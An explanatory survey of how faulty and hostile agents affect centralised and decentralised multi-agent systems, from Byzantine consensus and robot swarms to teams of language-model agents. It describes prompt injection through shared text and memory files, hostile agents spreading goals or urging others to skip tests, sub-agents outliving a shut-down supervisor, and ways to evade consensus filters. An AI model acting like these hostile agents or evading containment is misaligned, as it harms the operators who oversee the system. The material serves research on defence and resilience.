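# How adversarial behaviour spreads and is contained in centralised and decentralised multi-agent systems

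## Agents, control structures and ways of going wrong

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, computer programs or AI models, that exchange information or act in the same environment. Engineers use these systems to synchronise clocks in sensor networks, coordinate the movement of robots and, in the last few years, write software. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have studied what happens when one member breaks down or works against the rest. The problem takes a new form in teams of language models because their members exchange ordinary text, which can contain instructions as well as facts.

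Suppose ten agents are rewriting a company's billing program, and one starts telling the others to skip the tests. If nine workers report to a lead and hear only from it, a bad worker can advise only the lead. The lead may reject the advice, which limits the damage to that worker's share of the code, or accept it and order the other eight workers to skip the tests. If the lead itself is bad, all nine workers receive bad orders and have no other agent to ask.

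If all ten agents can talk freely, the bad one can reach the other nine in one round, though each of them also hears from eight sound agents. The power to switch off the bad agent may belong to a supervisor, to the group by vote, or to nobody. How far the bad agent influences the others, how quickly they can stop it, and what they lose in doing so depend at least as much on these arrangements as on the bad agent itself.

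### Agents, links and control

An agent here is a robot, program or language model that takes in information, decides and acts. Two agents form a system once one can affect the other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts any channel as a link, whether a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both agents read and write. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) also includes agents that interact only by changing a shared environment. If an operator blocks a bad agent's messages but lets it write to a shared folder, it can still affect the agents that read that folder.

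Some firms run multi-agent systems without having set out to. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in 2026 and found that few connected their agents on purpose, except in coding tools that start several workers at once. But agents serving different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

Testing each agent alone does not show whether the group is safe, because each agent acts on what the others produce. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in these systems "non-compositional", meaning that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are safe.

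Under centralised control, one agent or controller collects information and directs the others. Under decentralised control, each agent decides using its own information and what its neighbours tell it. Hybrid control mixes the two, for instance with local groups under a coordinator, or with a leader that the group can replace. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, built language-model versions of all three. In their centralised teams, an agent called the orchestrator split up the task and was linked to every worker, but the workers were not linked to each other. In their decentralised teams, every agent debated with every other until they reached a consensus. The hybrid teams had an orchestrator and a limited number of links between workers.

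*Who's the Mole?* (2025), a study of hidden malicious agents, summarises the trade-off in the usual way: a coordinator makes control simpler but creates a single point of failure, while peers are more robust but harder to coordinate. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) add that a failing coordinator is so damaging partly because the workers under it generally cannot see the whole task, which makes it hard for them to notice that their orders have stopped making sense.

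### Star, chain and mesh

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared several topologies using five copies of the same language model, labelled A1 to A5. The agents made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Topology | Who hears whom | Who gives the group's answer |
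| :- | :- | :- |
| Star | A1, the hub, exchanges messages with A2, A3, A4 and A5; these four leaves never hear each other | A1, after hearing all four leaves |
| Chain | A2 hears A1, A3 hears A2, A4 hears A3, A5 hears A4 | A5 |
| Mesh | Each agent hears three of the other four | All five, by majority vote |
| Fully connected | Each agent hears the other four | All five, by majority vote |

They also ran a cycle, a chain whose last agent reports back to A1 for a final decision. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies how beliefs move through agent networks. Its two extremes are the star, where everything passes through one point, and the fully connected network, where all agents deliberate.

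In a star, any message from one leaf to another has to go through the hub. In a chain, every agent depends on a single source, so A4 has no second account to check A3's against. The dense networks provide that second account but require more messages. If every link carries one message each way per round, five agents send 8 messages a round in a star and 20 in a fully connected network, while ten agents send 18 and 90.

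The position of a compromised agent can matter more than the number of agents compromised. When Chataigner and colleagues replaced the hub's first answer with a prejudiced one, about 27% of the leaves' decisions changed in Qwen3-8B, the model they examined most closely. Replacing the answers of up to three leaves hardly changed the hub's final decision.

### Three meanings of "centralised"

People call a system centralised when one agent makes the decisions, one agent relays all the messages, or one party monitors the others and can cut them off. These features often occur together, which is probably why the same word is used for all three, but a system can have one without the others.

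In the five-agent chain, A5 alone gives the answer, but no agent is linked to all the others and nobody monitors them. Kim and colleagues also tested an "independent" arrangement that centralises communication but not decision-making. Every agent sends its output to one aggregator, which joins the outputs together without comparing them or choosing between them. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (steering the work). *Run agents in parallel*, the AI company Anthropic's advice to users of its coding tool Claude Code, similarly treats who coordinates the work and whether the workers need to talk to each other as separate questions.

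One feature of that tool is centralised differently in each of the three senses. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams, still experimental and off by default, in which a lead session creates and assigns tasks. Decisions are therefore mostly central, though a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next free task. Teammates message each other directly, so communication forms a mesh. The power to cut off a teammate is mostly outside the team. The lead can only ask a teammate to shut down, and the teammate may refuse and explain why, but the human user can stop a teammate with a single key.

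Even the lead's power to approve plans is weaker than it looks. A teammate that has been planning in read-only mode sends its plan to the lead before starting work, but the software approves the plan on arrival without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's edits and commands still have to pass the ordinary permission checks. A diagram of such a team, with the lead at the top, would be of little use to someone worried about a bad teammate.

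The first power to look for in stopping a bad agent is the power to monitor agents and cut them off. Isolation, which means cutting a suspected faulty or adversarial agent off from the rest, works only if it extends to everything the agent has set in motion. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which an operator shuts down a supervising agent but the sub-agents it started keep running with nobody governing them.

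### How a member goes bad

A faulty agent unintentionally makes errors or stops working. An adversarial agent works against the group's goal, either by design or because someone has taken it over. The other members can see an agent's messages and actions but not its motives, so theorists classify bad members by what they do.

*Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives a clear version of this classification. It studies agents that each hold a number, such as a clock time or a heading, and keep adjusting it towards their neighbours' numbers until all agree.

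In the mildest case, an agent stops updating its value and keeps sending the same one to everyone. This is often harmful, because under the simplest averaging rule a single agent that never changes its value will pull all the others to it. If ten robots are settling on a direction and one jams while pointing east, the other nine will end up heading east, provided its signal reaches them all directly or through others.

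An agent that errs keeps working but makes mistakes, which aren't aimed at anyone. Language models are prone to this in ways that surprise people. In an example from Reid and colleagues (2025), an agent may summarise market trends flawlessly and then misread a graph in the same financial report. The other agents have no warning, because the wrong paragraph reads as well as the correct ones.

Some lying agents send the same false values to all their neighbours; LeBlanc and colleagues call these agents "malicious". Byzantine agents may do anything, including telling each neighbour something different. Suppose a bad robot tells B that the exit is on the left and tells C that it is on the right. When B and C compare what they heard, their reports conflict, and neither can tell whether the robot or the other recipient lied. If the robot had told both of them "left", they could have agreed on what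 it said and checked it together. The ability to send conflicting messages sets the strict limits on how many liars a group of peers can tolerate.

Whether an agent can tell different neighbours different things depends partly on the channel. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that the consistent liar is essentially a Byzantine agent restricted to broadcasting, so that every neighbour receives the same message. A designer can therefore stop a Byzantine agent from sending different messages to different neighbours by putting all communication on a shared board, but only if agents can't also message each other privately.

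The theory deliberately assumes that the bad agents know the whole network, its rules and each other's plans, so that even an agent that merely stops does so at the worst possible moment. A guarantee that holds against such opponents also covers ordinary breakdowns. The reverse does not follow, and an experiment with one careless agent is weak evidence of what a clever one could do.

### Damage that stays put and damage that travels

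Some bad agents spoil only their own share of the work. Bad behaviour spreads when an agent passes an error, instruction or goal to others and they act on it.

In the simpler form, the other agents build on a bad result. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. The damage often broadens at each step, but the downstream agents still work correctly when given correct input.

Isolating the original agent does not stop the behaviour once other agents have adopted it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas and goals that lead any agent that adopts them to pass them on. If three of the ten billing agents have picked up another agent's habit of telling others to skip the tests, removing that agent leaves three still doing it.

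*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) describes the threat as moving from bad messages to bad agents and then to bad shared state, the memory and files that all the agents rely on. Once the shared state is bad, rollback (returning to an earlier sound version) is much harder than it is for a single agent.

### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where the model plans a step, and the software carries out that step and returns the result to the model as new text.

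The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues used a typical arrangement. Six agents worked through a shared queue of coding tasks for 30 turns each. Each agent had a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that described its role and named the other agents. It also had a file called MEMORY.md, tools for reading and writing files and running commands, and a way to send private messages to the other agents. To introduce adversarial behaviour, the experimenters gave one agent a different system prompt, which contained an ideology and the aim of spreading it, and removed all its tools except messaging.

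A language-model agent receives all information about its task as text, whether from its owner, another agent or a web page. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the agent treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The attack can work without a break-in to the agent's software if the agent reads a page containing the injected instructions, or a message from another agent that has read that page.

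Persistent memory makes the effect last, because an agent writes files of this kind and reads them again in later sessions, after its conversation has been wiped. Wiping the conversation doesn't cure a misled agent that has already noted the false goal in its memory file, since the agent will read the goal again in the next session. Isolation is therefore incomplete if it covers an agent's messages but not its files.

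### What to measure

The simplest measure of spread is the share of agents affected, but two studies define "affected" differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Chataigner and colleagues ran each network with and without a planted answer and counted the decisions that differed. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if another language model judged that its final memory file clearly argued for the planted ideology. An agent can be affected in the first sense but not the second, since some models in the five-agent networks changed many decisions while moving away from the planted prejudice. Some also gave different answers from one undisturbed run to the next, so the count of changed decisions means little without that background rate.

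Harm to members can also differ from harm to the group's result. In one test of a five-agent mesh, planting false answers in four of the agents changed about 10% of individual decisions but only 5% of the group's final answers, because the majority vote overrode the rest. Resilience concerns the group's result, specifically how much of its normal performance a system keeps or regains when some members are faulty or adversarial.

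Kim and colleagues measure ordinary errors in two ways, with no hostile agent present. The first measure is a team's task failure rate divided by a single agent's, which was roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The second is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It was 17.2 for teams whose members never conferred and 4.4 for centralised teams. The 17.2 does not mean that those teams failed 17 times as many tasks.

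Containment means keeping the number of affected agents, or the damage they do, below a limit. It depends on both how fast the behaviour spreads and how long it takes to isolate the source. Suppose one agent in a group of ten is compromised, and each affected agent wins over one more in every round. After three rounds eight are affected, so a supervisor who takes that long to find the culprit has saved only two. People may be too slow for this, since failures among software agents can spread faster than any human can review them. This has led to interest in circuit breakers, which are automatic halts triggered when some threshold is crossed.

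Containment also adds overhead. Kim and colleagues put coordination overhead, relative to one agent working alone, at 58% for the independent teams, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid ones. The centralised teams had more overhead than the decentralised ones, although they have fewer links between agents.

Defences against hostile agents can also wrongly exclude good ones. In one protocol that LeBlanc and colleagues analyse, each agent ignores the most extreme values it receives, without trying to identify which neighbours are hostile. With nine neighbours, of which up to three may be hostile, an agent discards up to three of the highest values and three of the lowest. If it discards all six, at least three come from good neighbours, and all six do when no neighbour is hostile.

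## Agreement among peers when some of them lie

Peers with no supervisor have to agree among themselves on what to believe, and any liars in the group take part in the decision. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that two working computers cannot outvote a faulty third if it sends them different values. Engineers had assumed that they could. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about generals. Lamport later wrote that the main reason for this second paper was to give the problem its new name.

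### Three generals and four

Lamport and colleagues imagine several divisions of an army surrounding a city. The generals must all attack or all retreat, they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The paper reduces this to a smaller problem, in which one commander sends an order to the other generals, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If each general takes a turn as commander and sends his own opinion this way, the loyal generals all end up with the same list of opinions and can take a majority vote.

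With three generals and one traitor, no method works. Lieutenant 1 is loyal in both of these cases:

| | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Retreat |
| What Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 he was ordered to do | Retreat (a lie) | Retreat (the truth) |
| What Lieutenant 1 has to do | Attack, as the loyal commander ordered | The same as Lieutenant 2 |

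Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2, and he cannot tell which of them is the traitor. He must attack if the commander is loyal, so he also attacks if the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey an order to retreat whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore send them opposite orders, making one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Further rounds of messages don't help if the traitor keeps his story consistent.

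Adding a fourth general lets the loyal generals agree despite one traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders he has, retreating if there is no majority. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" plus whatever Lieutenant 3 claims, so both attack. If the commander is the traitor, he can choose what the lieutenants do but can't make them act differently from one another, because all three are loyal and pass on his orders truthfully. If he sends "attack" to two of them and "retreat" to the third, for example, each ends up with the same three orders and attacks.

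In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by having three generals simulate a larger group. Suppose some method let six generals withstand two traitors. Three generals could run it by playing two parts each. A single traitor among them would control only two of the six parts, which the method can withstand. Three generals could then withstand one traitor, which is impossible. The bound is the same for looser agreement, where the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

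The bound assumes that every message arrives, that its receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. It does not apply if an agent can impersonate others.

Tolerating more traitors takes many more messages, because the lieutenants have to relay what others relayed to them, over f + 1 rounds for f traitors. For one commander's order, the last round alone takes 6 messages with four generals and one traitor, 120 with seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 with ten generals and three traitors.

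### Signatures and trusted collectors

Much of a traitor's power comes from misreporting what others said, and unforgeable signatures take that power away. If three generals sign their orders, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat" order from a loyal commander. If the commander is the traitor and sends two different orders, the lieutenants can detect this by exchanging them, since both bear his signature. They can then both follow the default order, which is to retreat.

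With signatures, the loyal generals can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. A vote still needs an honest majority because traitors vote too, so the figure Pease and colleagues give for signed messages is 2f + 1 agents, where f is the number of traitors. A signature also proves only who sent a message, so an agent that an attacker has taken over will still sign its lies with a valid key.

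A trusted collector needs much less communication. Each agent sends it one number, and it returns the median, the middle value when the reports are in order. If three honest agents report 9, 11 and 12 and two liars both report 100, the median is 12. As long as the liars are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. If a third agent also reports 100, the median becomes 100.

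In a group of ten, the collector can therefore tolerate four liars, while peers without signatures can tolerate three. The collector needs ten reports and ten replies rather than thousands of messages, and a liar can't tell different agents different things because agents report only to the collector. These advantages disappear if the collector lies, because it can return any number, or a different one to each agent, and the agents have nothing to check it against.

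The choice depends on how likely the collector is to go bad compared with a third of the group. Suppose every agent, including the collector, has an independent 5% chance of being bad. Four or more of ten peers would then be bad only about one time in a thousand, compared with one in twenty for the collector. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful for language models.

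Some systems compromise by using a leader that the group can replace. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe existing teams of language models in which the leader proposes an answer and, if the leader turns out to be Byzantine, the group starts again with a new leader's proposal. A Byzantine leader then only delays the group, though several in a row can cause a long delay. The group may also accept a poor answer from a leader that is weak but not Byzantine.

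### Averaging without the extremes

Robots and sensors that need to agree on a number often can't send thousands of messages to do it. Plain averaging needs fewer, but has no defence against an agent that never changes its value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a small change to averaging called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced).

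In every round, each agent compares its neighbours' values with its own. It discards the f highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f, and does the same with the f lowest values below its own. It then averages the remaining values and its own, using weights the designer has chosen.

Suppose an agent whose own value is 10 receives 9, 11, 12 and 100, and the designer has allowed for one liar. The plain mean of the five numbers is 28.4. Under W-MSR, the agent discards 100 from above and 9 from below, and the mean of the remaining 10, 11 and 12 is 11. If the liar had sent 11.5 instead of 100, the agent would have discarded 12 and kept the lie, and the mean would have been about 10.8. A false value survives the cut only if it falls among the honest values or close enough to them to do little harm.

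W-MSR keeps the honest agents within the range of values they started with, whatever the network's structure. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents and made the one with the most neighbours malicious. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others out of their starting range and stopped them from agreeing. The honest agents did agree on a value inside the range when they used W-MSR, but the malicious agent could still have chosen that value by picking a number in the range and sticking to it.

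Whether the honest agents reach agreement depends on who is linked to whom. The usual measure of a network's strength is its connectivity, the number of agents one would have to remove to split it. If agents know the network's layout and can relay messages along separate routes, a connectivity of 2f + 1 is enough against liars who send everyone the same thing. W-MSR agents know only their neighbours, and even high connectivity does not guarantee that they will agree.

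LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly two agents in the other, which gives the network a connectivity of 5. One group starts at 0 and the other at 10, with f set to 2. Every agent sees two values that differ from its own and discards both as extreme, so no agent ever changes its value, even though all eight are honest.

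The rule requires some agent to hear directly from enough agents outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. When f is 2, an agent must hear from three outsiders for one outsider's value to survive the discarding, but in the eight-agent network no member of either group has more than two outside neighbours.

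One such agent may not be enough, because it may be the liar. The stricter (r, s)-robustness looks at all the agents in the two groups that have at least r neighbours outside their own group. Either these include every member of one of the groups, or there are at least s of them in total. The conditions for W-MSR to bring the honest agents together are then:

| What the liars can do | How many there are | Condition on the network |
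| :- | :- | :- |
| Send the same value to all neighbours | At most f in the network | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |
| Send the same value to all neighbours | At most f among any honest agent's neighbours | (2f + 1)-robust is sufficient; (f + 1)-robust is necessary |
| Send different values to different neighbours | At most f by either count | The network that remains without the liars is (f + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient |

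If the whole network is (2f + 1)-robust, the network without the liars is always (f + 1)-robust, so a designer can meet the last condition without knowing which peers lie.

A fully connected network of n agents has r equal to n/2, rounded up, which is the highest robustness possible for a network of that size. By the conditions in the table, a fully connected group with f liars needs at least 2f + 1 members if each liar sends everyone the same value. It can therefore tolerate any minority of liars, as the trusted collector can. If liars can send different values to different agents, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members, the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem.

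Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked the result in the first row of the table by computer, for networks whose links don't change (*Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*). They found and fixed imprecise wording in the original theorem and several gaps in its proof.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) treats the extra links as a trade-off for a rule that is easy to compute. Checking whether an existing network is robust is harder, because it means examining every pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do that. A designer can easily build a robust network, however, by starting with a small one and linking each newcomer to at least r + s − 1 existing members, whichever they are. The links don't all have to work all the time. In a further simulation, about half of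 them dropped out in nine rounds of every ten, and the honest agents still agreed, but more slowly.

### False friends and stubborn agents

Discarding extreme values helps only when the lies look extreme. If agents are choosing between two ordinary options, a liar can recommend the worse one. *Understanding the influence of adversaries in distributed systems* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) studies an adversary that poses as a friendly agent and whose influence can spread to agents it never contacts. The fuller version, *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017), derives the exact conditions under which the adversary succeeds.

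Each agent in the model chooses x or y. For each neighbour, it receives a payoff of 1 if both choose y, 1 + α if both choose x, and 0 if their choices differ. At each step, one randomly picked agent reconsiders. It usually takes the option with the higher total payoff, given its neighbours' current choices, but occasionally makes a mistake. Without an adversary, the group ends up on x whenever α is above zero. The adversary appears to some of the agents as an extra neighbour who always chooses y.

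In a ring, each agent has two neighbours. An agent whose neighbours both play x earns 2 + 2α from x and only 1 from y, even with a false friend, so it will switch to y only by mistake. Once one neighbour has switched, the agent earns 1 + α from x. It would earn 1 from y without a false friend, but with one it earns 2, which is more if α is below 1. An adversary that can see everyone's choices can therefore act as a false friend to agents at the edge of a group playing y, and spread y one agent at a time.

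In a ring of ten agents, an adversary permanently linked to k of them wins in the long run if α is below k/10. An adversary that can observe the group and move its links wins if α is below 0.5 with one false link, below about 0.67 with two, and below 0.9 with three. Knowing the group's state helps it a lot, since it would need nine fixed links to match three movable ones. An adversary that picks its targets at random each time wins if α is below 0.5, whether it reaches one agent or nine, though it probably wins faster with nine.

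Denser networks are harder for an adversary to disrupt. Brown and colleagues show that a fixed adversary with k false links can overturn an advantage of at most k divided by the number of links in the network. Five false links can overturn an advantage of up to 0.5 in a ring of ten agents, which has 10 links, but at most 0.11 if all ten agents are linked to each other, which takes 45 links. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, likewise found that among rings of different density, the one with the fewest links is the most susceptible. None of these agents has any defence, and a central controller could have ordered them all to play x. These results therefore measure how much a group loses when it removes the controller without adding another defence.

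Ballotta, Como and colleagues (*Can Competition Outperform Collaboration?*, 2024) suggest a defence that doesn't discard any of the neighbours' reports. Their agents follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, originally a model of people who change their opinions but stay partly attached to their first one. An agent's new value is λ times its own starting value plus (1 − λ) times the average of what its neighbours now report. λ ranges from 0, where the agent relies entirely on its neighbours, to 1, where it ignores them.

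In the earlier example, an agent starts at 10 and hears 9, 11, 12 and 100. Its neighbours' average is 33, so it moves to 21.5 if λ is 0.5 and to 12.3 if λ is 0.9. Against one very large lie, this rule does worse than discarding the extremes. It does better where the network is too weak for W-MSR. In the eight-agent example, with λ at 0.1 and no liars, the groups that started at 0 and 10 would settle at about 4.4 and 5.6, whereas W-MSR leaves them at 0 and 10.

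The drawback of this defence is that the honest agents still don't agree exactly. Raising λ limits the liars' influence but also makes agents use less of the information from their honest neighbours. Ballotta and colleagues show that the best setting is generally in between, and in their simulations the rule can outperform W-MSR. They measured performance by how close the honest agents came to the average of their own starting values, which is a stricter goal than agreeing on any value in the range. Their misbehaving agents sent a fixed wrong value plus noise and did not adapt to the defence.

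### Language models that won't follow the rule

A language model told to move towards the others may not do so, whereas a robot running W-MSR will do the arithmetic every time. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes an experiment in which 15 honest agents had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while hostile agents tried to keep them apart. All the agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and each could communicate with all the others. Under the generals' bound, 15 honest agents can withstand up to seven hostile ones.

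The honest agents often failed to agree even with far fewer hostile agents than that limit allows. In one set of trials, with ten per setting, they agreed 70% of the time with no hostile agents present, 10% with two and 30% with four. Giving them 30 rounds instead of 10 didn't reliably help. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it guarantees only that some method works, and these agents were improvising their own.

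Anand and Pappas then had software sort the proposals and remove the highest and lowest before the agents saw them. Agreement rose to 100% in the same settings, and stayed there when the software removed six values from each end even though only four, two or none of the agents were hostile. This is useful because an operator is more likely to know an upper limit on the number of hostile agents than the exact number.

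The test favoured the filter because the hostile agents were instructed to push towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes those values. Anand and Pappas say that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range could evade it. Agents agreeing on a whole number also have no reason to prefer one number to another, whereas most work that people give to language models has better and worse answers. Nor can one put five proofs or five repairs to a program in order and discard the extremes.

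### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the number with a score. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives, after working through the problem itself. It ignores any confidence that the sender reports.
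3. It looks at the answers that scored below its own and discards the f lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than f.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, or keeps the old one if it still believes it.

If an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, with f = 1, it discards only the answer scored 0.3. W-MSR has to discard both high and low values because a lie may be too high or too low, whereas here only a low score counts against an answer. Running seven agents for six rounds takes 91 language model calls, compared with seven if each agent answered once.

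Lee and colleagues prove two results for (f + 1)-robust networks in which no reliable agent has more than f bad neighbours. First, every agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer after discarding, and each answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it would give any reliable agent. Second, after discarding, there is always at least one agent whose information can reach all the others.

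Both guarantees concern scores and links, so the agents' answers can still be wrong. For example, three of seven fully connected agents might be hostile, with f set to 3. A reliable agent that misjudges the problem could then score the other three reliable answers lowest, discard them, and listen only to the three hostile agents, without contradicting the proofs. The agent whose information reaches everyone could also be hostile.

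In most of the tests, four honest agents ran on a stronger model, two honest agents on a weaker one, and one agent was hostile. Lee and colleagues compared their protocol with CP-WBFT, an earlier one that favours answers whose senders report high confidence. The hostile agents always reported full confidence. These are the accuracies of the stronger honest agents in fully connected networks, before any discussion and after six rounds:

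| Test | Stronger model | Self-Anchored Consensus | CP-WBFT |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 school competition problems (MATH, level 4) | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| 500 competition problems (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
| AIME 2025, a harder mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25, another contest, with three hostile agents and no weaker ones | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

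The results were similar in two sparser kinds of network and in networks of nine agents. The weaker honest agents usually improved, for instance from 42% to 55% on MATH-500.

CP-WBFT did so badly because it relied on the hostile agents' own reports of their confidence, which is a good reason not to build on such reports. The comparison is much weaker evidence of how well the scoring would work against a capable liar. The hostile agents replayed answers that a weak model had given to questions of a different kind, and an agent that works through the problem itself should easily mark those down. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this one behaviour, with one-off questions and no use of tools.

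In the last row of the table, each of the four honest agents got every problem right on its own, so a vote among the seven first answers would have been right every time, by at least four to three. After six rounds of discussion under Self-Anchored Consensus, the group's majority was right on 93% of the problems. The protocol limited the harm that the hostile agents did through discussion, but a vote without discussion would have avoided it. Discussion is easier to justify where honest agents differ in ability, as on MATH-500.

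### When honest agents make the same mistake

All the bounds above count bad agents regardless of why they are bad. Lee and colleagues class any agent that gives a wrong answer as Byzantine, even if the error is unintentional, so f has to cover all of them. For sensors that fail independently, f might stay small. But copies of one language model have the same training and tend to get the same questions wrong, so the number of wrong agents may jump from none to nearly all.

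On the MATH problems, each of the stronger agents was at first right about 81% of the time. Four such agents would all be wrong on about one problem in 770 if their mistakes were independent, and on nearly one in five if they always made them together. The results look closer to the second figure. After six rounds, the majority of the honest agents was right on 78% of the problems, the same rate as a single strong agent, so voting added nothing. But discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, so shared weaknesses may not be the whole explanation.

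Scoring doesn't solve the problem, because the agent that scores an answer may have the same blind spot as the agent that wrote it. If so, it will give high marks to the copies that share its mistake and low marks to the one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues name a version of this as a main weakness of their protocol, where an overconfident agent can reject correct answers from reliable neighbours and stay wrong.

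In the MIT thesis *Designing Generative Multi-Agent Systems for Collective Intelligence and Resilience*, Dao (2025) varied the size of groups of language-model agents, their prompts and how they worked together, and added malicious agents that supplied wrong information. Larger groups were more accurate and more resilient, but processed more text. This fits the bounds if the number of malicious agents stays the same while honest ones join. Adding agents should help less if the new ones share the existing members' mistakes, and not at all if malicious agents join in proportion.

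Dao also found that prompting agents to first consider the general principle behind a question made them more accurate and less likely to be led into false statements by malicious agents. Group chat was highly vulnerable to malicious members, while several other ways of organising the agents offered some protection, including one in which they work through a shared blackboard.

One would not predict the weakness of group chat from the Byzantine generals problem, because every member reads the same messages and the limit of one third on liars no longer applies. But the generals only count the messages they receive, whereas a language model reads the argument in them and may be persuaded by it. In a group chat, a single message exposes every member to a liar's argument at once.

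## Robot swarms with lying members and failing leaders

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by communicating with whichever others are nearby, without a central controller. No robot is essential, so the swarm can lose several and carry on. According to *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots*, this advantage applies only to failures that don't influence other robots. Byzantine robots, which do influence others, can keep the whole swarm from doing its task. In most swarm experiments, robots exchange much less than language models do, often only the name of the option they favour, so a hostile robot has to rely on repetition.

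### Zealots and loud options

Suppose a swarm has to choose between two sites, A and B, and A is better. Each robot favours one site and advertises it to its neighbours, more often if the site is better. Robots that favour A therefore send more messages, and the swarm normally drifts towards A. *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) models the effect of zealots, robots that never change their opinion. In the basic attack, the zealots favour B and advertise it as often as the other robots advertise A.

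Under the simplest decision rule, the voter rule, a robot adopts the opinion in one of the messages it receives, chosen at random. If q is B's quality as a fraction of A's, and z is the number of zealots per ordinary robot, the model's equations imply that the share of ordinary robots favouring B settles at z/(1 − q), or at 100% if that exceeds 1.

If B is half as good as A, ten zealots per 100 ordinary robots keep 20% of the ordinary robots on B. Antonic and colleagues count a decision once 70% agree, so the swarm still chooses A. With 20 zealots, 60% are on A and 40% on B, and the swarm never decides. With 40 zealots, 80% end up on B, so the swarm chooses B.

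Under the majority rule, a robot reads eight messages and adopts an opinion only if more than half of them express it. This amplifies whichever opinion is ahead, so the swarm rarely gets stuck. A swarm that starts evenly divided goes to B as soon as messages for B outnumber messages for A, which happens when z is above (1 − q)/2. The equations give these tipping points, in zealots per 100 ordinary robots:

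| Quality of B relative to A | Voter rule: swarm chooses A up to | Voter rule: swarm chooses B from | Majority rule: swarm switches from A to B at |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The closer the sites are in quality, the fewer zealots it takes to tip the swarm, though choosing the wrong one then matters less.

Antonic and colleagues rate the majority rule as more robust, partly because they score a deadlock as worse than choosing B, the poorer site. With 30 zealots per 100 and B half as good as A, the majority-rule swarm picks B, while the voter-rule swarm picks neither site. A designer who could send a person to look at both sites might prefer the deadlock.

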